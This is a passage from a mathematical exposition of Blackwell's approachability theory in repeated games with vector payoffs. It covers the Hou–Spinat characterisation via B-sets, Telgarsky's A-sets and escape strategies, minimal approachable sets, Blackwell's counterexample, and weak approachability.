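The points on the arms nearest the diagonal are (½, 0) and (0, ½), both about 0.354 away. After 100 rounds the average is therefore at least 0.346 from the target, whatever the player does. The opponent's guarantee holds even if the player sees each of the opponent's actions before choosing. Such a player can put every payoff on an arm, but if the opponent alternates between Left and Right, the average still tends to (½, ½), at distance ½ from both arms, as it did for the imitating player.

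The B-set condition fails at (¼, ¼), whose nearest points in the target are (½, 0) and (0, ½). If the player projects onto (½, 0), the halfspace to force is z₁ − z₂ ≥ ½. But z₁ − z₂ = p + q − 1, so the opponent can keep this difference at or below 0 by playing Right. Projecting onto (0, ½) fails in the same way when the opponent plays Left.

*Response-Based Approachability and its Application to Generalized No-Regret Algorithms* shows that if a set passes the response test, its convex hull is approachable. The hull of the two arms is the region of the payoff triangle where z₁ + z₂ ≥ ½. The player can approach this hull just by playing p = ½ in every round, because the coordinates of the expected payoff then add up to ½.

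### A B-set made of two segments

The following target in the diagonal game is a B-set but is not convex. It is the union of two segments:

- the slanted segment from (½, 0) to (0, ½), which the player forces with p = ½, since the payoff is then (q/2, (1−q)/2);
- the base from (0, 0) to (1, 0), which the player forces with Top, since the payoff is then (q, 0).

For any point z outside the union, the nearest point of the union lies on one of the segments. That segment is convex, so the halfspace at the nearest point contains all of it, and the player can force the halfspace with the action that forces the segment. From (0.4, 0.4), for example, the nearest point is (¼, ¼) on the slanted segment, and the player plays p = ½. The halfspace z₁ + z₂ ≤ ½ does not contain the right half of the base, but it doesn't need to, because the player only has to keep the next payoff in the halfspace.

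The same reasoning shows that any finite union of B-sets is a B-set. Here K is √2, the distance from the payoff (0, 1) to the target point (1, 0), so the average is within 0.0142 of the union after 10,000 rounds.

### An approachable set on which the greedy rule fails

Now suppose we remove from the base every point (a, 0) with a below 0.8, except (½, 0), which also belongs to the slanted segment. This leaves the slanted segment and a separate piece from (0.8, 0) to (1, 0). Telgarsky describes the general case, where the target is a union of two forceable segments with a small part missing from one of them.

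The player can still approach the damaged target by playing p = ½ in every round, which keeps every expected payoff on the slanted segment. But the target is no longer a B-set. From (0.7, 0) the nearest point is (0.8, 0), so the B-set condition requires the player to force z₁ ≥ 0.8, but an opponent who plays Right makes z₁ = 0. The linear programme gives w = 0.08 for every p. For a nonconvex target, this shows only that the greedy rule has no suitable action.

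Suppose the first round is Top-Left, so that the average is (1, 0). This point is in the target, so the greedy rule allows any action. If the player keeps playing Top, the opponent can keep the average at (1, 0), at distance 0 from the target, for any number of rounds by playing Left.

After n rounds, the opponent switches to Right for good. Every payoff from then on has first coordinate 0, whatever the player does. After m more rounds, the first coordinate of the average is n/(n + m), which reaches 0.65 when m is about 0.54n. Every point of the slanted segment has a first coordinate of at most 0.5, and every point of the isolated piece has one of at least 0.8, so the average is then at least about 0.15 from the whole target. This happens around round 154 if n = 100, and around round 1,538,462 if n is a million.

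The opponent can choose n as large as they like, so no waiting time T works for ε = 0.1. Nothing the player does after the switch can prevent this, since the mistake was to let the average stay in the isolated piece until so late. The same play does no harm on the undamaged union, because if the player keeps choosing Top, the average slides left along the base, which lies entirely in the target.

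The opponent can do even better if the player keeps choosing Top whenever the isolated piece is the nearest part of the target. By playing Left with probability 0.7 from the first round, the opponent holds the average at (0.7, 0) forever, at distance 0.1 from the target. The greedy rule permits the player's choice, since every p gives the same w there. So this strategy fails even under the looser definition of approachability, which requires only that the distance tend to zero against each opponent.

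The outcome depends on choices the greedy rule does not specify. If the player starts with p = ½ and repeats it whenever the average is in the target, the average never leaves the slanted segment.

### Aiming at the inner B-set

The player can instead find a B-set inside the target and apply the greedy strategy to that set alone. By the theorem of Hou and Spinat, such a set exists whenever the target is approachable. In the damaged example, the inside condition fails at (0.8, 0), the left end of its piece, because a proximal normal there points left and the player cannot force the corresponding halfspace. If we shorten the piece, its new left end fails for the same reason, so no point of the piece belongs to any B-set within the target. We therefore discard the piece and keep the slanted segment.

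A player who aims at the slanted segment leaves the isolated piece immediately, although it is part of the original target. After Top-Left, the nearest point of the segment is (½, 0), so the player has to force z₁ ≤ ½, and the linear programme gives Bottom. If the opponent plays Left again, the payoff is (0, 0) and the average after two rounds is (½, 0). If the opponent plays Right, the average is (½, ½), about 0.354 from the segment, and the usual bound applies from there.

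Finding the inner set is harder in general. Telgarsky does not see a tractable way for a player to detect the damaged part while aiming at the whole target. To compute the largest B-set inside a given closed set, As Soulaimani and colleagues point to numerical methods from the theory of differential games that do not require working out any trajectories of play. These methods cannot be fast for every game unless P = NP, because when the target is a single point, the largest B-set inside it is either that point or empty, and Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that deciding which is NP-hard.

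## How Hou and Spinat completed Blackwell's theorem

By Blackwell's theorem, every closed set that contains a B-set is approachable, since the player can aim at the B-set. Blackwell also proved the converse for convex targets, but it remained open for other closed sets. Some closed set with no B-set inside it might have been approachable by a strategy quite unlike the greedy one. The damaged target of the previous section contains a B-set, the slanted segment, so it is not a counterexample.

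No counterexample exists, because of the following theorem:

A closed set is approachable if and only if it contains a nonempty B-set.

The B-set must be nonempty because the empty set satisfies the B-set condition trivially. If a player can approach a closed set with any strategy, however slowly, then the greedy strategy aimed at a suitable part of the set also approaches it, at the rate K/√t.

### Two proofs, thirty years apart

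Hou proved the missing direction in *Approachability in a Two-Person Game* (1971). According to Telgarsky, the proof relies on a rather abstract notion that Hou called "insufficient subsets", the parts of a target from which the opponent is sure to make progress. In Hou's game, each round's payoff is drawn from a probability distribution over vectors that depends on the pair of actions played.

Hou also showed that, under certain conditions on the moments of these distributions, only their means affect which sets are approachable. Sackrowitz (1972), in *A Note on Approachability in a Two-person Game*, proved the same result assuming only that the means exist. In the diagonal game, for example, replacing the payoff (1, 0) for Top-Left with a lottery that gives (10, 0) with probability 1/10 and (0, 0) otherwise would not change the approachable sets. The result also covers payoffs with infinite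 variance, such as one that exceeds s with probability s^(−3/2) for every s ≥ 1, which has mean 3.

When each player has finitely many actions, only the mean payoffs matter. For each pair of actions, we can draw in advance the noise for its first use, its second use, and so on. Let S_n be the sum of the first n noise terms for one pair. After t rounds, that pair's noise has shifted the average by at most max over n ≤ t of ‖S_n‖/t, whatever the players did. By the law of large numbers, this bound tends to zero as long as the mean exists. The noise therefore can't help the opponent in the long run, and it can't help the player either, since a player in the game without noise could simulate it.

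Spinat found the same characterisation independently in a 2000 doctoral thesis and published it as *A necessary and sufficient condition for approachability* (2002). The journal's page for the article lists five references, including Blackwell's paper but not Hou's or Sackrowitz's. Later authors divide the credit differently. Perchet and *On an unified framework for approachability in games with or without signals* name Spinat but not Hou. Fournier and colleagues credit both, while As Soulaimani and colleagues credit Spinat and add a "see also" for Hou. Telgarsky calls the theorem Hou's and says Spinat rediscovered it.

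### Deleting a point the player cannot use

The proof starts with a closed approachable set S and removes the parts that no successful strategy can use. We can assume that S lies in the convex hull of the payoffs, so it is bounded.

Suppose the inside version of the B-set condition fails at a point e of S, for a proximal normal p. Then, whatever the player does, some opponent action makes ⟨p, f(x, y) − e⟩ positive. By the minimax theorem the opponent has one mixed action y₀ that does this against every x, and since the player's mixed actions form a closed and bounded set, there is a number a > 0 with

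⟨p, f(x, y₀) − e⟩ ≥ a for every x.

Now suppose the average payoff is exactly at e after n rounds and the opponent plays y₀ for the next m rounds. Because payoffs are linear, the mean payoff of these m rounds is f(x̄, y₀), where x̄ is the average of the player's mixed actions. The overall average has therefore moved a fraction λ = m/(n + m) of the way from e to f(x̄, y₀). Its squared distance from the point e + p is now at most

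‖p‖² − 2λa + λ²K².

With λ = a/K² this equals ‖p‖² − a²/K², which is less than ‖p‖². (If p is longer than K, we can shorten it and it remains a proximal normal.) So the average is in the open ball of radius ‖p‖ around e + p, which contains no point of S by the definition of a proximal normal. The average is therefore at least some distance δ > 0 from S, where δ doesn't depend on n or on what the player did.

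If the average starts within δ/2 of e instead of exactly at it, the opponent can still push it to a distance of at least δ/2 from S. Suppose a strategy keeps the average within δ/4 of S against every opponent from some late round N onwards. Under this strategy, the average can't come within δ/2 of e after round N, because an opponent could then switch to y₀ and break the guarantee.

We can therefore delete from S the open ball of radius δ/4 around e. Suppose that in a late round the average is within ε ≤ δ/4 of some point of S. That point can't be in the deleted ball, because the average would then be within δ/2 of e, which we have just ruled out. So the average is within ε of the part of S that remains, and any strategy that approaches S also approaches this smaller set.

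#### The damaged target, one disc at a time

In the damaged target, the condition fails at (0.8, 0), the left end of the isolated piece, and the opponent's action y₀ there is pure Right.

If the average is at (0.8, 0) after 900 rounds and the opponent plays Right for 100 more, the first coordinate drops to 0.72. The average is then at least 0.08 from the piece and even farther from the slanted segment. So we can take δ = 0.08 and delete the disc of radius 0.02 around (0.8, 0). The piece now starts at (0.82, 0), where the condition fails for the same reason, and playing Right works at least as well from there.

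Eleven discs, centred at 0.80, 0.82 and so on up to 1.00, remove the whole piece. The slanted segment remains, and because it is a B-set, nothing more can be deleted. Every strategy that approaches the damaged target must therefore approach the slanted segment.

### Reaching a B-set in the limit

The deletions may not end after finitely many steps. They produce a shrinking sequence of sets S₁ ⊇ S₂ ⊇ …. The natural candidate for the B-set is their intersection, which is nonempty because nested nonempty sets that are closed and bounded always have a common point.

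The intersection may still contain bad points if the deleted balls shrink too fast. In the damaged target, discs of radius 0.01, 0.005, 0.0025 and so on would remove less than 0.02 of the piece in total, and the rest would never be deleted.

Perchet's sketch of Spinat's proof uses Zorn's lemma to show that the approachable closed subsets of S include a minimal one, meaning one that contains no smaller approachable closed set. By the lemma, a family of sets ordered by inclusion has a minimal member if every chain in the family has a lower bound in the family. A chain is a subfamily in which any two sets are nested. A minimal approachable closed subset must be a B-set, because otherwise we could delete a ball from it and get a smaller approachable set. This proves that S contains a B-set but gives no way to construct it.

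To use the lemma, we must show that every chain of approachable sets has an approachable lower bound. The obvious candidate is again the intersection, but the definition of approachability makes it hard to show that this set is approachable.

#### One strategy for every ε

A set is approachable when one strategy works for all ε. Perchet calls a set 0-approachable when the player may use a different strategy for each ε. Some authors, including As Soulaimani and colleagues, use this weaker property as the definition of approachability.

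The weaker property passes easily to intersections. Let E be the intersection of a decreasing sequence E₁ ⊇ E₂ ⊇ … of closed and bounded sets. For any ε, some E_n lies within ε/2 of E. (The survey prints this inclusion backwards.) A strategy that brings the average within ε/2 of E_n therefore brings it within ε of E. The same reasoning covers chains that cannot be listed as a sequence, which Zorn's lemma also requires.

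This argument gives a new strategy for each ε, because each E_n may have its own. Perchet credits Shie Mannor with pointing out that the lemma is therefore not obvious for approachability itself. The player would have to combine infinitely many strategies into one, and running them one after another may not work unless the target is convex.

Suppose the player alone chooses whether the payoff is 0 or 1, and the target is {0, 1}. Let the strategy for ε = 0.1 be "always 0" and the strategy for ε = 0.01 be "always 1". Either strategy, played from the start, keeps the average in the target. But a player who switches from the first to the second after round 100 has an average of ½ at round 200, as far from the target as possible. If the strategies for smaller and smaller ε continue to alternate, and each runs long enough to bring the average close to its own point, the average will cross ½ repeatedly.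 This can't happen when the target is convex, because the mean of points near a convex set is also near it.

Perchet's proof therefore works with the weaker property, 0-approachability, until the end. The deletion argument still holds, since it only uses a strategy for one small enough ε at a time. So Zorn's lemma shows that every 0-approachable set contains a minimal one, which is a B-set. The greedy strategy approaches this B-set with a single rule that doesn't depend on ε. Every 0-approachable set is therefore approachable in the stronger sense, so the two definitions agree.

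The difficulty doesn't arise in the deletion sequence, because the strategy that approaches S also approaches every S_n and therefore their intersection. It arises only when applying Zorn's lemma, where the sets being compared may not come from a single strategy.

#### The gap in Spinat's Lemma 1

Telgarsky remarks in an appendix that the proof of Spinat's Lemma 1, a statement about limits of approachable sets, "appears to be incomplete", but does not say which step is missing. Telgarsky then uses a different argument to prove a stronger version, which states that if closed, bounded and approachable sets U₁, U₂, …, nested or not, converge in the Hausdorff metric, their limit U is also approachable. Two sets are within δ of each other in this metric if every point of each is within δ of the other set.

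The proof uses the characterisation theorem, but it isn't circular because Telgarsky established that theorem without this lemma. Each U_i contains an inner set that the greedy strategy can approach (a B-set in finite games). Some subsequence of these inner sets converges to a limit that lies in U. If the condition failed at a point of this limit, it would also fail, by nearly as much, for every inner set close enough to the limit, but the inner sets all satisfy it. The limit therefore satisfies the condition, and the player can approach it. Either this lemma or Perchet's argument through the weaker property is enough to fill the gap in the proof, so the theorem is not in doubt.

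### A proof without deletions

For expected payoffs, As Soulaimani and colleagues prove the theorem without deleting anything. They start from one of the player's strategies and look at where it can lead.

The limit set of a strategy consists of every point that the average can come arbitrarily close to at arbitrarily late times, against some opponent. This set is always a B-set. If the B-set condition failed at one of its points, an opponent could bring the average close to that point very late in the game, then play y₀ to push it a fixed distance away from the limit set. This is a contradiction, because every point the average can reach at arbitrarily late times is close to the limit set.

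If the strategy approaches S, its limit set lies in S, and the proof is finished. If the player has only a separate strategy for each ε, the limit sets lie within ε of S. As ε tends to 0, they accumulate on a set inside S that is also a B-set. In their continuous-time version of the game, As Soulaimani and colleagues carry out this argument.

In the diagonal game, the limit set of the imitation rule p_t = 1 − q_{t−1} is the longer diagonal, from (0, 0) to (½, ½). A steady opponent can bring the average to any point of the lower half, an alternating opponent brings it to (½, ½), and an opponent who switches between the two can reach the points in between. The limit set is a B-set, as it must be, but not the smallest, since it contains D.

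### Games without a minimax theorem

The deletion argument above uses the minimax theorem to find y₀ and relies on the set of mixed actions being closed and bounded to find a. Telgarsky proves a version of the theorem that needs neither and assumes only that payoffs are bounded. The payoffs need not be linear, and the action sets can be arbitrary.

The minimax theorem is unnecessary because both the definition of approachability and the B-set condition in effect let the opponent see x before choosing y. If the player can't force the payoff into a halfspace, then for each x the opponent has a y that puts the payoff outside it. An opponent who knows the player's strategy can work out each x in advance and choose such a y. The payoffs then all lie outside the halfspace, and so does their mean.

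For example, in the matching game with pure actions only, an opponent who knows the player's strategy can choose whether each round is a match or a mismatch, and so can bring the average to any point of [0, 1]. The only closed subset of [0, 1] that the player can approach is therefore the whole interval, which agrees with the theorem.

Without compact action sets, the B-set condition is too strict. Suppose the player alone picks the payoff, which can be any number strictly between 0 and 1. The player can approach {0} by choosing ½, then ¼, then ⅛ and so on. But {0} is not a B-set, because the condition requires a payoff of at most 0 and every available payoff is positive.

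Telgarsky therefore relaxes the condition. Suppose φ is a possible average outside S, ψ is a point of S nearest to φ, and a halfspace contains ψ and has a boundary that crosses the segment from φ to ψ at a right angle before reaching ψ. S is an A-set if the player can force every such halfspace. In the example, {0} is an A-set because the player can force z ≤ c for every c > 0. Telgarsky proves that a set is approachable exactly when it contains a nonempty, closed and bounded A-set.

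However, the player's halfspaces only nearly touch the target, with tolerances that must become small on average. If the player's action set is compact and f is continuous in the player's action, as in finite games with mixed actions, every A-set is a B-set.

#### How much each pass deletes

Telgarsky's proof replaces Zorn's lemma with explicit passes. If the player can't force a halfspace whose boundary is a distance τ from ψ, then no approach strategy can use the points within

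ε(τ) = τ²(√(γ² + τ²) − γ) / (8(4γ² + τ²))

of ψ, where γ bounds the size of the payoffs. For small τ this is about τ⁴/(64γ³), which is tiny. In pass k, Telgarsky deletes balls around all the points ψ where such a failure occurs with τ at least 1/k.

The printed definition gives every ball in pass k the radius ε(1/k), which is too small. The radii shrink like 1/k⁴, so with γ at least 1 they add up to less than 0.02. On the damaged target, the passes would leave most of the isolated piece in place, and the limit would not be an A-set. The convergence proof instead uses a ball whose radius depends on the size of the failure at its centre. With the balls defined that way, each pass removes at least a fixed length of the piece, and the proof works. Removing the isolated piece, which took eleven discs above, then takes more than a thousand passes, but the number is still finite.

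If the original set is not approachable, the passes delete all of it in finitely many steps, and the opponent can use the sequence of deletions to force the average out of the target.

### The versions side by side

The table includes the proof by As Soulaimani and colleagues, which uses the weaker definition of approachability.

| Version | Sets covered | Direction proved | Assumptions | Main tool |
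|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (1956) | B-sets; closed convex sets | B-sets are approachable; both directions for convex sets | Finite games | Greedy strategy; minimax theorem for convex sets |
| Hou (1971) | All closed sets | An approachable set contains a B-set | Random payoffs with moment conditions, later removed by Sackrowitz | Insufficient subsets |
| Spinat (2002) | All closed sets | An approachable set contains a B-set | Finite games | Deletion and a minimal approachable subset |
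| As Soulaimani and colleagues (2009) | All closed sets | Both | Finite games, expected payoffs | Limit sets in a continuous-time game |
| Telgarsky (2011) | All sets | Both, with A-sets in place of B-sets | Bounded payoffs only | Deletion in passes, with tolerances |

### Minimal approachable sets

Spinat's approach also shows what the smallest approachable sets look like. A closed set is minimal approachable if it is approachable and no smaller closed subset of it is. Such a set contains a B-set and can't be larger than that B-set, so it must be a B-set itself. As Soulaimani and colleagues report Spinat's proof that every closed and bounded approachable set contains a minimal one, and that minimal ones are connected, meaning they don't fall into separate pieces.

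A set can contain several minimal approachable sets. In the diagonal game, D is minimal because no proper subset of it is response-satisfiable. The slanted segment from (½, 0) to (0, ½) is also minimal. If the opponent always plays Left with probability q ≠ ½, the only payoff on this segment that the player can obtain is (q/2, (1−q)/2). A closed approachable subset must therefore contain all these points, and so the whole segment. The union of the two segments is a B-set that contains two minimal sets, which cross at (¼, ¼).

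Both of these sets are convex. When payoffs are single numbers, a minimal set is always convex, because a connected set on the line is an interval. In higher dimensions, a minimal set need not be convex. Telgarsky mentions, as a favourite example, an approachable nonconvex set in Spinat's paper that has no smaller approachable subset.

The following game also has such a set. The opponent chooses the first coordinate of the payoff and the player chooses the second, and each coordinate is 0 or 1. With mixed actions, the expected payoff (y, x) can be any point of the unit square. The target is the arc

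z₂ = z₁(1 − z₁), for z₁ between 0 and 1,

which rises from (0, 0) to a height of ¼ and falls back to (1, 0). It is not convex, since the straight line between its ends runs below it.

The arc is a B-set. The tangent to the arc at the point with first coordinate u has height u² at the left edge of the square and (1 − u)² at the right edge, so inside the square it stays between heights 0 and 1. If the average is below the arc, the player chooses 1, so the payoff has second coordinate 1 and lies on or above every tangent. If the average is above the arc, the player chooses 0, so the payoff has second coordinate 0 and lies on or below every tangent. Either choice forces the halfspace that the greedy strategy requires. The ends of the arc need no separate argument, because no other point of the square has an end as its nearest point on the arc.

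The convergence is fast. Let E be t times the height of the average above the arc, negative if the average is below it, and let u be the first coordinate of the average. If the opponent plays y and the player's choice is a, E changes in the next round by

a − y(1 − y) − (y − u)² · t/(t + 1).

This is between 0 and 1 when a = 1 and between −1 and 0 when a = 0. A player who chooses 1 when E is zero or negative, and 0 otherwise, therefore always keeps E between −1 and 1. The average is never more than 1/t from the arc.

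The player cannot approach any proper closed subset of the arc. If the opponent always plays the same y, the first coordinate of the average stays at y, and the arc has only one point with that first coordinate. A closed subset that the player can approach must therefore contain this point for every y.

The same reasoning applies to any smooth curve that crosses the square from left to right and whose tangents stay between heights 0 and 1 throughout. So even this small game has infinitely many minimal approachable sets, some straight and some curved.

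## What the opponent can do when the target is out of reach

The theorem of Hou and Spinat determines which closed sets the player can approach, but not what the opponent can do about the others. If such a target is convex, the opponent can exclude it by repeating a mixed action to which the player has no reply that puts the expected payoff in the target. A nonconvex target can be out of reach even when the player has such a reply to every mixed action, so repeating one mixed action won't exclude it. Sometimes the opponent can exclude the target with another strategy, as with the two arms in the diagonal game, but in an example of Blackwell's no strategy excludes it.

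### Blackwell's example

Perchet works through the example, which uses this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Bottom | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

If the player chooses Bottom with probability p and the opponent chooses Right with probability q, the expected payoff is (p, pq). The player alone controls the first coordinate. The target consists of two vertical segments:

- the left piece, the points (½, y) with y between 0 and ¼;
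- the right piece, the points (1, y) with y between ¼ and 1.

The target passes the response test. If q is at most ½, the reply p = ½ gives (½, q/2), which is on the left piece. If q is larger, Bottom gives (1, q), which is on the right piece.

Suppose first that the player knows the game will last 2N rounds. The player chooses Bottom for the first N rounds, which gives an average of (1, s), where s is the share of those rounds in which the opponent chose Right. If s is at least ½, the player continues with Bottom. The second coordinate then ends at ¼ or more, so the final average is on the right piece. If s is less than ½, the player switches to Top, which pays (0, 0) whatever the opponent does, and the final average is (½, s/2), on the left piece. For example, if the opponent plays Right in 20 of the first 50 rounds of a 100-round game, the final average is (½, 0.2). If the number of rounds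 n is odd, the player can ignore the last one, which moves the average by at most √2/n.

Without a known horizon the player fails, because neither piece can be held. Suppose a strategy kept the average within 0.1 of the target from some round onwards. The two pieces are ½ apart, so the regions within 0.1 of them are separated by a gap of 0.3. From round 5 on, a single payoff moves the average by less than that, so the average would have to stay near one piece forever. The opponent can prevent this in both cases:

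- Near the right piece, the opponent plays Left. Every payoff then has second coordinate 0, and the second coordinate of the average falls below 0.15, which is more than 0.1 below the piece.
- Near the left piece, the opponent plays Right. Every payoff then has two equal coordinates, and the average drifts towards the diagonal z₁ = z₂, which is 0.177 from the piece.

If the opponent starts in round n, either manoeuvre takes fewer than 6n further rounds. The target is therefore not approachable.

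The opponent cannot exclude the target either. Exclusion would require keeping the average payoff at least a fixed distance from the target at every late round, and the player can prevent this by repeating the known-horizon strategy in longer and longer blocks. Let the first block have 2 rounds, and let each later block k be k times as long as all the earlier rounds together. The average payoff within each block ends on the target. At the end of block k, the earlier rounds make up only 1/(k+1) of the total, so the overall average is within √2/(k+1) of the target. The blocks end at rounds 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on.

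Between visits, the average can move away from the target. If the opponent plays Left during the first half of a late block, the average comes close to (1, 0), which is a distance of ¼ from the target.

The block strategy depends on unlimited memory. No convex subset of the target is approachable, so by Lehrer and Solan's result on bounded recall, the opponent can exclude the target against a player who sees only the last k rounds, for any fixed k. The time the opponent needs may depend on the player's strategy. Lehrer and Solan note that if one waiting time had to work against all bounded-recall players, this kind of excludability would be equivalent to ordinary excludability, which fails here.

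### Weak approachability

Blackwell's example suggests a weaker goal, in which the players know the length of the game and only the final average counts. A set S is weakly approachable when

for every ε > 0 there is an N such that, for every n ≥ N, the player has a strategy that brings φ_n within ε of S against every opponent.

A strategy for weakly approaching S may depend on n and has to bring the average near S only in round n, whereas an approach strategy has to keep it there in all late rounds. S is weakly excludable if, for some δ > 0, the opponent can weakly approach the set of points at distance δ or more from S. When the players draw their actions at random, the definition uses the expected distance.

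Blackwell's target set is weakly approachable. A convex set is weakly approachable only if it is approachable, because the opponent can exclude any convex set that is not approachable.

Sorin (2008), in *Approachability Theory and Differential Games*, restates the definition of weak approachability using games with scalar payoffs. Let v_n be the value of the n-round game in which the player tries to minimise the expected distance from φ_n to S and the opponent tries to maximise it. S is weakly approachable exactly when v_n tends to 0. It is not obvious that v_n must converge. The player might do well in games of some lengths and badly in others, however long the games become, and S would then be neither weakly approachable nor weakly excludable.

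Blackwell conjectured that every set is either weakly approachable or weakly excludable. Hou worked on weak approachability in 1969, and Vieille proved the conjecture in 1992 in *Weak Approachability*.

### Replacing the long game with a continuous one

Vieille's proof compares a long repeated game with a differential game, in which both players act continuously and a differential equation describes how the state of play changes. According to Soulaimani and colleagues, Vieille first moved from drawn actions to expected payoffs, then to a differential game of fixed duration, and finally carried the strategies back to the repeated game.

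To make the comparison, we squeeze the n rounds into one unit of time, so that each round lasts 1/n. At time t the players choose mixed actions x(t) and y(t), and the running total G starts at 0 and changes at the rate

dG/dt = f(x(t), y(t)).

At time 1 the total G(1) is the average payoff of the whole game. The player wants it close to S, and the opponent wants it far away. As n grows, the n-round game approximates this one more closely.

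Let V(t, G) be the final distance from S if both sides play optimally from time t with running total G. At the end, V(1, G) is simply the distance from G to S. Before that, the total moves by f(x, y)·dt in a short time dt, which changes V by ⟨∇V, f(x, y)⟩·dt, where ∇V is the gradient, the direction in which V rises fastest. Under optimal play V stays constant, so

∂V/∂t + v(∇V) = 0,

where v(λ) is again the value of the scalar game with payoff ⟨λ, f(x, y)⟩. The minimax theorem enters here. At each instant the players face a scalar game in the direction ∇V, and since that game has a value, the order in which they move does not matter. V can have kinks, so the equation has to hold in a generalised sense there.

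For a halfspace ⟨λ, z⟩ ≤ c with λ of length 1, the solution is

V(t, G) = max(0, ⟨λ, G⟩ + (1 − t)·v(λ) − c).

For the remaining time 1 − t, the opponent can make the total grow in the direction λ at the rate v(λ), but no faster. At the start, V(0, 0) = max(0, v(λ) − c), which is 0 exactly when the player can force the halfspace.

In Blackwell's example V(0, 0) is 0, but V can rise if the player plays badly. If the player mixes evenly up to time ½ against an opponent who plays Right, the running total is then (¼, ¼). If the opponent continues with Right, the final average has equal coordinates of at most ¾ whatever the player does, so it ends at least 0.177 from the target. V is therefore at least 0.177 at time ½. If the player chooses Bottom until then instead, V stays at 0.

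The differential game always has a value, V(0, 0), which is never negative. If it is 0, S is weakly approachable, and if it is positive, S is weakly excludable.

Perchet and Quincampoix (2018), in *A differential game on Wasserstein space*, give a longer proof with an especially direct last step from continuous time back to rounds. They divide the unit of time into N equal intervals and let the player change action only at the start of an interval, using only what the opponent did before it. They prove that this restriction does not change the value of the game. In a repeated game of n rounds, each interval becomes a block of k rounds, with fewer than N rounds left over. Apart from a short stretch at the start, the average after kN rounds matches the continuous game exactly, and the leftover rounds shift it by at most 2Nκ/n, where κ bounds the length of the payoffs. With 100 intervals, κ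 = 1 and 10,050 rounds, each block has 100 rounds and the other 50 shift the average by at most 0.01.

The test V(0, 0) = 0 is exact, but it is harder to apply than the B-set condition. Checking a B-set means solving one scalar game for each point and normal direction, whereas computing V means solving an equation over all times and running totals. A different continuous-time game, with no final time, characterises B-sets.

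### Avoidable sets

Telgarsky obtains a different either-or theorem by keeping Blackwell's definition of approachability and weakening what the opponent has to achieve. A set S is avoidable when

there are a strategy of the opponent and an ε > 0 such that, for every T and every strategy of the player, the average φ_t is more than ε from S at some round t ≥ T.

To avoid a target set, the opponent has to push the average payoff out of it again and again, but does not have to keep it out. Every excludable set is avoidable, and no set is both approachable and avoidable.

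Blackwell's target is avoidable. The opponent plays Left whenever the average is within 0.1 of the right piece and Right whenever it is within 0.1 of the left piece. By the earlier argument, the average then cannot stay within 0.1 of the target forever. The opponent can follow this rule without knowing the player's strategy. Against the block player, the average repeatedly returns to the target, and the opponent drives it out each time.

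| Property | Which rounds count | May the strategy depend on the horizon? | Blackwell's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approachable | all late rounds | no | no |
| Excludable | all late rounds | no | no |
| Avoidable | some round after every T | no | yes |
| Weakly approachable | the last round | yes | yes |
| Weakly excludable | the last round | yes | no |

Telgarsky proves that every set is either approachable or avoidable if the game has the minimax property, meaning that in every direction λ the scalar game ⟨λ, f(x, y)⟩ has a value and both players have optimal actions. Finite games with mixed actions have this property.

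The theorem requires avoidability, which is stronger than the failure of approachability. If S is not approachable, then for each strategy of the player there are a distance and opponent strategies that defeat it, but these may depend on the player's strategy. Avoidability requires a single opponent strategy and a single distance that work against every strategy of the player.

### The escape strategy, layer by layer

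Telgarsky builds this strategy from the deletion argument of the previous section. If the target S is not approachable, the passes leave a finite sequence of shrinking sets

S = S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ … ⊇ S_N = ∅.

The points deleted in each pass form a layer, and Telgarsky compares the layers to the rinds of an onion. Around every deleted point the opponent has a mixed action that pushes the average away from the set that was left at that stage. The escape strategy uses these actions in order, from the inside out:

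1. Wait until a single round can move the average only a little.
2. Find the deepest set S_i that the average is close to. The average is then near a point deleted in the next pass.
3. Repeat the opponent's action for that point until the average is clearly away from all of S_i.
4. If the average is still close to S, it is now close only to larger sets in the sequence, so go back to step 2.

Each push leaves the average in a layer further out, so after at most N pushes the average is outside S. If it later returns to S, the opponent starts again. In Telgarsky's version, the opponent chooses a new action whenever the layer changes. Holding each action until the average has left S_i makes it easier to see why the process ends.

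The layers of Blackwell's target determine which actions the opponent needs. The B-set condition fails at (1, ¼), the lower end of the right piece, because a downward normal there requires the player to force z₂ ≥ ¼, but an opponent who plays Left keeps z₂ at 0. After we delete a short stretch above this point, the new lower end fails for the same reason, so the deletions continue up the piece to (1, 1). On the left piece, the deletions run down from the upper end (½, ¼). A normal pointing up and to the left there requires z₁ − z₂ ≥ ¼, but an opponent who plays Right keeps z₁ − z₂ at 0. The opponent therefore uses the same action for every layer of a piece, and the escape strategy reduces to the two-part rule above.

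In general each layer can need its own action, and the escape can be very slow. Each push has to replace a fixed fraction of the average, so the number of rounds it takes is proportional to the number already played. If that fraction is a tenth, each push makes the game 10/9 times as long, and a hundred layers make it about 38,000 times as long.

Telgarsky contrasts this strategy with the player's greedy rule, which uses only the current average. The opponent needs the whole list of layers, with an action for each region of each layer, before making the first push. But the greedy rule is this simple only when the target is already a B-set. If the target merely contains a B-set, the player first has to find it, and the natural way to do that is the same series of deletions.

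Hou's 1971 proof already used an opponent of this kind, but with insufficient subsets instead of halfspaces. By working with halfspaces, Telgarsky could see exactly where the minimax property matters. It lets the opponent leave each halfspace without first seeing the player's action, so the opponent can commit to the escape strategy in advance.

### A game in which neither side succeeds

If the scalar games have no value, a set may be neither approachable nor avoidable. Telgarsky shows this with scalar payoffs. An example is the earlier matching game with pure actions only, where the target is all numbers up to ½.

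As we saw earlier, an opponent who knows the player's strategy can hold the average at 1, so the target is not approachable. It is not avoidable either, because a player who knows the opponent's strategy can mismatch in every round and hold the average at 0.

The trouble comes from the gap between 1, the smallest payoff the player can guarantee when moving first, and 0, the payoff the player can get when moving second. The target is a halfspace, so its shape is not the cause. Mixed actions close the gap and make the target approachable.

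### When the player cannot see what happened

Mixed actions do not guarantee an either-or result if the player has too little information. In a game with partial monitoring, the player sees only a signal, which may reveal little or nothing about the opponent's action or the payoff. Perchet (2011), in *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring*, gives an example in which the player receives no signal at all and the opponent sees everything:

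| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom | −1 | 0 |

The target is the interval from 0 to ½. If the player uses Top in a share p of the rounds, the average payoff is p − 1 against an opponent who always plays Left and p against one who always plays Right. The player's choices cannot depend on what the opponent does, so an opponent who knows the player's strategy also knows p. Always playing Left when p is at most ¾ puts the average at least ¼ below the target, and always playing Right when p is larger puts it more than ¼ above, so the target is not approachable.

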